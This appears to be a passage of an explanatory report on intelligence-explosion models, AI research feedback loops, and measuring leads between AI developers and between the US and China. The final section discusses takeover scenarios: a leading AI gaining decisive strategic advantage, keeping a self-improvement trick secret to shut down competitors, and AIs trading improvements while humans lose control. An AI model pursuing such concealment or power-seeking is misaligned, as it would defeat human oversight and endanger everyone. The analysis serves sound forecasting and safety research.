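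*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI companies can substitute computing power for employees, using spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing power per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, meaning that when salaries rose by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee.

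The result reversed when Whitfill and Wu assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Progress then depends on how many experiments near that size a company can afford. Each one became more expensive even as computation became cheaper, because the models grew so quickly. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

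The condition for an intelligence explosion depends heavily on which estimate is right.

| Elasticity between labour and experiments | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times labour's share of research input is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves (β is below 0) |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible. If it were true, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an intelligence explosion on their own.

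The middle condition is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill estimate that labour's share of research input is about one third, so r would have to be above 3. Equivalently, r multiplied by that share would have to be above 1, but the product is 0.63 for their central language model estimate of 1.89 and below 0.5 for the other two.

Neither elasticity estimate is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, and the employee counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it means that the number of large experiments never changes in the data.

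An elasticity below 1 would still allow a large temporary acceleration, though not an endless one. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which unlimited AI labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast, compared with twice as fast at an elasticity of 0.5. At 30 times the current pace, software would make two and a half years of progress every month, until new ideas became harder to find and progress slowed.

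Better software might also reduce the compute that experiments need. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past and could keep doing so. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, the number of useful experiments stays the same if researchers use the same improvements to build more capable models and must test their ideas on models of that new standard.

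This dispute is therefore mostly about whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. Sometimes they do, and AI might find ways to make such predictions more reliable. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how many improvements they find. Companies would have to pay for the largest tests, because checking a method at full scale requires training a very large model.

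### More researchers or better researchers

The standard model treats more copies of an AI as equivalent to a better AI. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. Ord calls the process in the standard model an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, because it increases the number of AI workers without necessarily making them more intelligent.

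*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the effects of AI capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. The model holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. This is the same weak-link problem that limits growth in the wider economy, but here human researchers can move to the remaining tasks. Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks gives the following limits.

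| Share of research tasks AI can do | Most research possible, however efficient AI becomes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 times what humans could do alone |
| 90% | About 370 times |
| 99% | About 130,000 times |

If only capability improves, there is too little AI labour. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power to run the equivalent of 1,000 more. Even if AI learns to do every research task, the company can never do more research than 2,000 people could, because it would be spreading the same computing power across more tasks.

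Tadepalli therefore replaces r with two returns, one for efficiency and one for capability, and both must be above 1 for an intelligence explosion. The return to efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli estimates that AI became about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold. These estimates put the return to efficiency at 1.07, barely above the threshold.

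The return to capability is harder to calculate because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in its tests. If the pattern continues, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work, so the share left for humans would fall from 50% to 20% and then to 8%. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and calculates a return of 3.45.

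| Return | Baseline | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The 49% is the share of simulations in which both returns are above 1, with inputs drawn from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli says it should not be read as the probability of an intelligence explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

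The estimates of efficiency growth also vary the most. Learning its true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, whereas learning the true values of all the other inputs would remove only 24%. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The model has large gaps. It leaves out computing power for experiments, which may bias its results towards an explosion. It treats superhuman skill at choosing research directions only as greater efficiency on that task, which could bias them against one. It also never reaches full automation, although the share of tasks left for humans can become extremely small. The capability calculation assumes that METR's software tasks resemble all AI research, which is doubtful for work that computers can't mark.

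### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues use a condition that also applies before AI has automated all research. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in software quality would make software improve more than 1% faster, with computing power and human labour held fixed.

In the basic model, better software has two effects. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI more capable, which speeds up research. The strength of the second effect is how much software improves capability multiplied by how much capability speeds up research. For example, if a 1% improvement in software raises capability by 0.5%, and each 1% increase in capability makes research 1.2% faster, the second effect contributes 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. If the first effect contributes 0.3, the total is 0.9, which is below 1, so progress slows down. If AI later becomes more useful,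 and each 1% increase in capability makes research 1.6% faster, the total rises to 1.1 and progress accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the actual gain had been about 9% per point since companies launched coding agents. Productivity doubles after about eight points at 9%, compared with about five at 15%.

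This suggests that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but the gain was rising. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it shares the weaknesses of other uplift estimates. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough.

Their paper appeared in September 2026, before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI. METR's result makes a strong feedback loop more plausible, but it doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself. Anthropic was also adding computing power and staff, and the condition is about what would happen without any such growth. A company could keep accelerating for years by buying more computers, even if its software progress would slow down without them.

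The feedback could also be strong for some abilities and weak for others. AI can quickly test changes to its own code and learn from the results, but biological experiments are slower and more expensive. AI might therefore become much better at making AI more efficient without improving as much at medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which make AI more efficient, from "broad" ones, which affect the wider economy. Even the narrow loop could weaken if AI improved only at some kinds of algorithmic research and the other kinds limited overall progress.

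To measure the loop properly, they want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. They also ask how companies divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. These figures would also help with the dispute about experiments, since estimates of labour's share now rely partly on guesses.

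### Feedback through hardware and the economy

If software improvements alone can't sustain the acceleration, better hardware might. AI can help design chips, and more or better chips can run more AI researchers. This feedback can make growth accelerate even if neither software nor hardware improvements would be enough alone.

For example, suppose that λ is 0.8 and β is 1 in both software and hardware research, and that AI does all the work. Doubling software quality doubles the number of AI researchers, which makes software research 1.74 times as fast. But ideas also become twice as hard to find, so software's growth rate falls to 0.87 times its old value. If hardware quality doubles too, there are four times as many AI researchers, which makes both kinds of research 3.03 times as fast. Ideas are now twice as hard to find in each field, so both growth rates rise to 1.52 times their old values.

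*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies such links between several areas of research and adds the economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress reaches a singularity within six years when AI automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors.

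They also find that tasks AI can't yet do needn't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. This agrees with Tadepalli's result that the speed of automation can matter more than whether AI has already automated everything. But according to Chan and colleagues, nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will hold back progress.

Hardware feedback is also much slower than software feedback. A company can start using a better training method almost immediately, whereas a new chip may need years of manufacturing and construction. An explosion that depends on hardware could take years to begin, even if the model shows its eventual growth being just as extreme. The simulation is too simple to support a precise date, so the six-year figure is best treated as evidence that small amounts of automation elsewhere can matter.

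### Progress in rounds

The models above that reach infinity all describe improvement as continuous. In practice, AI improves in rounds. Researchers find a better method, train or update a system with it, and then use that system to look for the next improvement. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and argues that it determines whether growth can reach infinity in a finite time.

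Suppose every round takes six months and squares the system's score. A score of 2 becomes 4, then 16, 256 and 65,536 after two years. The score grows far faster than exponentially, but it is still finite on any date, because only finitely many rounds have happened by then. Making each round's improvement larger doesn't change this.

Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement get shorter. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI takes over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs doing this work then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on.

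| Doublings completed | Computing speed | Date if every round takes 2 years | Date if each round takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| 2 | 4 | Year 4 | Year 3 |
| 3 | 8 | Year 6 | Year 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | Year 8 | Year 3.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | Year 20 | Less than 2 days before year 4 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | Year 4 |

The improvement per round is the same in both cases. Only the length of the rounds differs.

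Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the lengths of the rounds, and the improvements are the amounts by which each round raises A, then growth is singular if and only if

- the lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the improvements add up to infinity.

Growth is singular only if the rounds shrink towards zero length fast enough. If they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length has no limit, so growth is never singular. Ten rounds take 2.9 years, a thousand take 7.5 and a million take 14.4. Solomonoff's rounds halve in length each time, so their total length is finite, and adding just one point to A in each round is enough for A to reach infinity in that time.

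The doubling time can't replace the generation time in this test. In the squaring example, the score doubles once in the first round, twice in the second and four times in the third. Every round takes six months, but the average doubling time falls from six months to three months and then to six weeks, and keeps falling towards zero. A forecaster who extrapolated the doubling times would predict a singularity that can't happen.

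Using improvements in rounds can make a large difference well before the growth formula reaches infinity. The next table uses the formula from the 17-month example to compare AI that can use each improvement immediately with AI that can use its improvements only every three months.

| Months since the start | Software quality with immediate improvements | With three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
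| 12 | 13 | 5.2 |
| 18 | 1,900 | 18 |
| 24 | No finite value | About 110 |
| 36 | No finite value | About 330,000 |

After 18 months, software quality is about 100 times as high when improvements take effect immediately as when they arrive in rounds. Progress with rounds is still fast, with quality rising about 3,000-fold between months 24 and 36. The same kind of delay made very short takeoffs less likely in the AI Futures Model once it included the time needed to train each new AI.

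Companies also have many feedback loops with different generation times. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades, while improving pretraining takes months. An AI agent might improve its own tools within seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. More efficient training would shorten some of the longer loops, though he thinks each kind of loop probably has a minimum generation time.

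Even in continuous models, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. If dA/dt equals A × log A, A grows doubly exponentially but stays finite on every date. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew. The standard model can't produce this result because it raises A to a fixed power, so any acceleration that continues under it ends in a singularity.

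### Four phases

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through four phases:

1. Human researchers set the pace, and AI improves exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the research and shortens each round. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. AI keeps improving exponentially, but at machine speed.
4. AI approaches some limit on its ability, and progress levels off.

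For example, suppose each round improves AI by 50%. With six-month rounds, AI becomes 2.25 times as good each year. If automation gradually cuts the rounds to one month, growth accelerates until AI becomes about 130 times as good each year. It then continues at that rate until AI nears the limit.

The laws of physics could set the limit on AI's intelligence, but silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might each stop yielding improvements much earlier. Two companies with different methods could therefore end up at different levels of intelligence.

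This sequence depends on each round improving AI by the same percentage. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers improve, the gains per round shrink, and the machine-speed phase might slow down almost as soon as it begins. So r, the returns to research effort, still matters under Ord's theorem. Progress in a year depends on how much AI improves in each round, which r affects, as well as on how many rounds the generation time allows.

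Ord uses r for the whole exponent of A, which is 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β. With their values, both come to about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.4, r would be 1.5 by their definition and 1.2 by Ord's. Both definitions have a threshold of 1, so they give the same answer about whether progress accelerates, but using one r in the other's formula would give the wrong speed.

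Measurements taken early in an explosion can't show which phase comes next. The growth rate rises throughout the second phase, regardless of whether the rounds will eventually shrink from six months to five months or to one day. Ord argues that returns above 1 over some period are only limited evidence that growth will explode, and returns below 1 only limited evidence that it won't, because returns could change later. He suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If those times stopped falling while AI's growth rate was still rising, further acceleration would have to come from larger gains in each round.

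## Defining and measuring a lead

Ord expects that if AI speeds up its own development, the capability gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind will widen. The rival might still be the same number of months behind, so whether the lead has grown depends on whether it is measured in capability or in time.

The time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. The capability ratio is the leader's level divided by the follower's level on a stated measure. A lead can also be a share of a total, such as one company's share of all AI computing power or all AI research output.

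These can move in opposite directions. In the table, a company starts with one competitor. Later, progress is much faster and eight more companies are competing.

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of research output | 6 months | 1 month |
| Time lead over the nearest competitor | 4 months | 2 months |
| Capability ratio | 1.6 | 4 |
| Competitors, all at the same level | 1 | 9 |
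| Company's share of all research output | 61% | 31% |

The company could truthfully tell investors that its lead had grown two and a half times and tell a regulator that it had halved. Of the three measures, only the share counts all the competitors together, which matters if they might cooperate.

Real measures of a lead also conflict. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart in performance. But the United States led by 50 models to 30 and had $285.9 billion of private AI investment, while China led in publications. A percentage gap depends on the scale used, so the 2.7% doesn't show that the two countries are almost equal.

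### Two companies on the same curve

Suppose that a company's speed of progress depends only on its current level, so that any company at level 100 improves as quickly as any other company did at level 100. In symbols, dA/dt = f(A), with the same f for everybody. Adding up the time needed for each small gain gives

time from level a to level b = ∫ₐᵇ dA / f(A).

This formula includes neither the date nor the company. If the leader reaches 100 in January and takes ten months to get to 300, it reaches 300 in November. A follower that reaches 100 in May also needs ten months, so it reaches 300 the following March. The time lead is four months at both levels and every later one, whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

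The capability ratio behaves differently. The follower's level today is the leader's level four months ago, so the ratio is simply how much the leader has grown in the past four months. If the time lead is τ and the leader's average growth rate over that period is g, then

capability ratio = A(t) / A(t − τ) = e^(gτ).

The ratio therefore shrinks towards 1 if the growth rate falls towards zero, stays constant if the growth rate is constant, and grows if the growth rate keeps rising. The next table shows this for a four-month lead. In the linear column, the leader starts at zero and gains the same number of points every month. In the exponential column, its points double every six months. In the super-exponential column, its monthly growth rate rises by one percentage point each month.

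| Months since the leader started | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.49 |
| 24 | 1.20 | 1.59 | 2.41 |
| 48 | 1.09 | 1.59 | 6.30 |
| 120 | 1.03 | 1.59 | 112 |

After a year, the three ratios are almost the same. After ten years, the linear follower has nearly caught up in level and the super-exponential follower is far below its leader, although both are still four months behind.

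Like a growth rate, the ratio depends on the scale, and taking logarithms can turn a constant ratio into a shrinking one.

### When progress speeds up

For exponential growth, the ratio is 2^(time lead / doubling time).

| Doubling time | Time lead | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 1.6 |
| 1 month | 4 months | 16 |
| 1 month | 20 days | 1.6 |

In the last row, the lead shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, so their ratio is unchanged. Whether the second or third row is more realistic depends on why the follower is behind. If the follower waits for the leader's employees to change jobs or publish their methods, AI may not shorten the wait, and the lead stays at four months. If it uses AI to work out the same methods six times as fast, the lead shrinks to 20 days.

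Kokotajlo (2019) relies on this distinction in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. If technology advances 10 times as fast, a 3-year lead is worth as much as a 30-year lead at the old pace, and if it advances 100 times as fast, a 0.3-year lead is enough. But the argument fails if leaks also speed up by at least a factor of ten. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later called one of the post's key arguments flawed, but the condition about leaks follows from the arithmetic above.

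Under hyperbolic growth, the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's grows without limit as the leader approaches its singular date. If the leader has s months left until that date, its level is C/s for some constant C. A follower four months behind has s + 4 months left, so its level is C/(s + 4), and the ratio is (s + 4)/s. The table sets C to 48.

| Months before the leader's singular date | Leader | Follower | Capability ratio | Ratio if the leader's current growth rate had applied for four months |
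|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 48 | 9.6 | 5 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 96 | 10.7 | 9 | About 3,000 |

The last column shows how far off the exponential formula can be during an explosion. One month before the singular date, applying it with the leader's latest doubling time gives a ratio of 55. The true ratio is 5, because the leader grew much more slowly for most of the past four months. An accurate estimate has to use the leader's growth over the whole lead.

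The ratio of the leader's software quality to the follower's also stays lower when improvements take effect in rounds. In the earlier example, software quality approaches infinity at about 19 months. With a follower six months behind and improvements that take effect immediately, the leader's software is 5 times as good as the follower's after 12 months and almost 150 times as good after 18. If improvements take effect every three months, the ratios are about 2.5 and 3.5.

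A large ratio may not last, either. If both companies' AI levels off at the same limit, the follower reaches it four months after the leader and the ratio returns to 1. This leaves open what the leader can do in those four months.

### What moves competitors off the curve

Followers can often progress faster than the leader did at the same level, because the leader has already shown what works. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Ideas also reach followers when researchers gossip, publish papers and change employers.

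Another shortcut is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a better one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company match a broad range of abilities with several times less computing power. It works less well for small models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

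Copying still takes time. If the leader uses a model privately for six weeks before releasing it, and the follower learns the method on release day and trains for three months, the follower ends up four and a half months behind. The follower can reduce this delay only by learning the method before release or training faster. The leader can lengthen it by keeping its best models to itself, which also prevents distillation.

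Ideas and people also move towards the leaders. The companies with the most computing power read their competitors' papers, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

Computing power is the leader's biggest advantage. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. More computing power allows more experiments, larger models and, increasingly, more AI researchers, which could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of computing power stays the same.

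A lead based on computing power doesn't follow the constant-time-lead rule. If both sides' effective compute grows by the same factor each year, the ratio between them stays fixed, and the time lead is how long the follower needs to grow by that ratio. With twelvefold growth a year, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of about 11 months. If distillation makes the follower three times as efficient, the lead falls to about 6 months. If growth on a logarithmic scale then becomes twice as fast for both, the lead falls to about 3 months. Here faster progress shortens the time lead but doesn't change the ratio, as in the 20-day example above.

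Ho doubts that imitation and distillation can fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage. But he thinks the ratio of computing power between American and Chinese companies has not changed much, which would explain why the gap in abilities hasn't either.

### Closed models over open ones

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but closed models are available only through their developers. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. For each day, they took the open model with the highest ECI score and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than it. The gap is the time since that date.

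"Not significantly better" is a generous test, because an open model passed if it beat the older model in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. Edwards and Emberson would have found a gap of six months if they had required a higher score outright. They also found an average difference of 8 ECI points on any given day. Epoch AI found that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so 8 points equal about seven months of progress. Similar data can therefore fairly be described as showing a gap of four, six or seven months, depending on the measure.

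Open models have not necessarily fallen further behind since October 2025, when Epoch AI reported a three-month gap. That figure was an average over almost three years, while the newer one covers five months.

Public benchmarks probably make the lead look too small, because developers can train their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models* records when the first closed model and the first open model passed each of a series of scores on 17 benchmarks. For example, o1-preview passed several scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones 4.3 months later. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

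Part of that difference may come from how the models are tested. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside companies, whose software sometimes makes the models perform slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to some of the questions in one supposedly private benchmark, which could make closed models look better than they are.

The lead also varies by subject. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models had the hacking abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at 6 to 7 months. The two used different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap grew again over the summer.

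### Looking backward and looking forward

All of these estimates measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The time lead in the takeoff models is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two measures are equal if the follower moves along the same curve as the leader, but they can differ greatly when the leader makes a sudden jump.

In June 2026, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), it matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. Fable 5 did not change the backward-looking gap of 3.4 months, since GLM-5.2 would have matched the same older model without it, but it considerably increased how much open models still had to improve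 to catch up.

A forward-looking estimate of a lead requires a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) extended the trend in Chinese ECI scores to the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. On that trend, Chinese models would reach Mythos's level in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. The backward-looking gap on the same index was about 5 months. The forecast assumes that Chinese progress stays on trend. It also relies on a conversion from Anthropic's in-house score, because Mythos had no official ECI score.

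### The United States over China

Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to late 2025 the best Chinese models were on average 7 months behind the best American ones, with a range from 4 to 14 months. Much of that range comes from the timing of releases. The gap grows by a day every day between new Chinese models, then drops suddenly when one is released. It reached 14 months just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, in May 2024. The measured gap can therefore shrink sharply overnight without any change in either country's research.

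The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about 8 months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about 2 months behind. CAISI's figure is more convincing because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that were not public.

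The eight-month gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also be expressed as a capability ratio, using CAISI's scores. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 13 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a chance of about 93%.

In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest American models at designing web pages. By scaling01's calculations, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to agents and short coding tasks. On a preliminary ECI score, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

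The difference was larger in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In another test, the American models took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. The capability ratio for full control is therefore infinite, although Kimi K3 made partial progress on many of the tasks. China had erased the American lead in web design, but not in hacking or general ability.

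### Internal models over released ones

Most public comparisons use release dates, so they measure the lead between products. To get the lead between the companies' internal systems, we add the leader's delay before release to the product lead and subtract the follower's. If the products are 7 months apart, and the leader waits 3 months before release while the follower waits 1, the internal lead is 9 months.

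These delays vary widely. Buck, of Redwood Research, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for ten months. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview about six weeks before its launch. Counting from that earlier date, scaling01's forward-looking gap would be more than 12 months instead of 11.

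Buck guesses that working at a leading AI company is as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is an estimate of what employees know that is useful for safety, not of the company's lead in ability. He expects competition to shorten release delays for now. A company that was confident of its lead would feel less pressure to release, and its private lead could grow without outsiders noticing.

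The final table converts some of these time leads into capability ratios. The first ratios are for a measure that doubles every four months, as scaling01 reports for time horizons. The second are for the same time leads if doubling speeds up to once a month.

| Lead | Months | Ratio if doubling takes 4 months | Ratio if it takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, internal use over launch | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
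| Closed over open models, ECI (Epoch AI) | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| United States over DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | 8 | 4 | 256 |
| Closed over open models, private benchmarks | About 9 | 4.8 | 512 |

At today's pace, the lead of closed models over open ones, measured as a ratio, looks 2.4 times as large on private benchmarks as on the ECI. With monthly doubling, the same difference between the two measures would make it look 32 times as large.

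## Deciding when a lead is decisive

A capability ratio of 512 doesn't by itself show what the leader could do to everyone else. Bostrom calls a lead a decisive strategic advantage if it gives one actor technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor can have this ability without using it. If it does, it may create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination.

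### The gap between rivals and the length of takeoff

Bostrom compares the length of takeoff with the leading project's lead over its nearest rival. According to *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a summary of the relevant chapter, he found that leading projects in past technology races were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If takeoff is shorter than the lead, the leader finishes before its nearest rival starts, but if takeoff lasts decades, several projects go through it at almost the same time.

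Suppose AI ability grows 1,000-fold during takeoff, at a constant growth rate, and hardly changes before or after. The table gives the leader's ability divided by the follower's when the leader finishes takeoff.

| Length of takeoff | Follower 3 months behind | Follower 2 years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 12 months | 5.6 | 1,000 |
| 20 years | 1.1 | 2 |

Which of the two gaps is right hardly matters if takeoff lasts days or decades, but it matters a great deal if takeoff lasts a year, which is closer to current forecasts.

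The middle row also depends on the shape of growth. If the same 1,000-fold rise is hyperbolic, most of it happens in the last few weeks. A follower three months behind has improved only fourfold when the leader finishes, so the ratio between them is about 250 instead of 5.6. Bostrom makes the same point about a rival that begins its takeoff before the leader's is over.

The argument holds only if the follower stays behind for the whole takeoff, and Bostrom accepts that ideas may leak or that a government may seize the leader's gains. A large lead also has to belong to one actor. KatjaGrace notes that copies of a single AI could do more than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because thousands of customers might control them for their own purposes.

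### One project or the whole economy

The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson was mainly about whether the follower stays behind. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local rise in one AI's ability. According to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he thought the rise would take weeks or hours and leave that AI far smarter than anything else around.

Yudkowsky's best argument is about what stops improvements from spreading. He notes that China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that richer countries had already produced. Chimpanzees, by contrast, never caught up with early humans, because no useful human genes crossed into their species. In 2008 he thought AI systems were more like the chimpanzees. A chess program could use a database of stored games, but it couldn't use what a differently designed program had learned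 from them. An AI that improved its own code would therefore benefit at once, while its rivals would have to translate the improvement before they could use it.

Secrecy is also worthwhile if improvements compound quickly. In Yudkowsky's deliberately extreme example, an AI finds a simple trick that makes it superintelligent five seconds later. A rival is unlikely to find the trick in those five seconds, and the AI would gain more by waiting than by selling the trick for a billion dollars. In a less extreme version, the final surge turns a seven-day lead into a large technological gap, and the leader can shut down its competitors.

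Hanson's best argument is that the rest of the world is also trying to innovate. He thinks of intelligence as a large collection of skills, each of which needs its own improvements. Companies that sell their improvements to each other can draw on everybody's work and reinvest the income. A project that keeps its improvements secret gives up that income, and the tools that speed up its research may speed up its competitors' research too.

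In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson also argued that farming and industry produced much less dominant winners than the early evolution of life, in which one form seems to have wiped out all the others. He attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily and to shared standards. He expects any jump in growth to be worldwide unless the barriers to sharing AI improvements turn out to be more like those between humans and chimpanzees.

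In a contribution to KatjaGrace's post, Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the world. Even then, it would produce only $10 trillion a year, about a tenth of today's world output. A commenter replied that the team needn't outproduce the whole economy if it could overpower the world's armies. Christiano thought this would be harder, because a state could confiscate a rich company's assets. The required gain has shrunk as AI companies have grown. A company that spends $100 billion a year needs a 100-fold gain to reach $10 trillion.

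Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, favoured his side of the debate with Hanson. *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes how the program learned without any human games and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. It used none of the knowledge humans had accumulated over centuries, which on Hanson's view should have been hard to do without. Hanson answered that one system built around one simple tool is little evidence of what a broad system needs. This is a fair reply for Go, where a program can generate unlimited practice games with clear results.

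General AI models now do many tasks that Hanson would have expected specialised software to do. But methods such as those behind reasoning models spread between companies within months, so the barriers to sharing are much lower than Yudkowsky supposed in 2008. By 2013 he had conceded that open-source chess programs were improving faster because their developers shared algorithms. Neither development shows what will happen once AI does nearly all the research, when secrecy may become easier and more profitable.

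Humans could also lose control in a worldwide takeoff, even if no single AI has a decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky notes that AI systems could trade improvements with each other while human brains, which can't install them, fall behind.

### A three-year lead in a faster world

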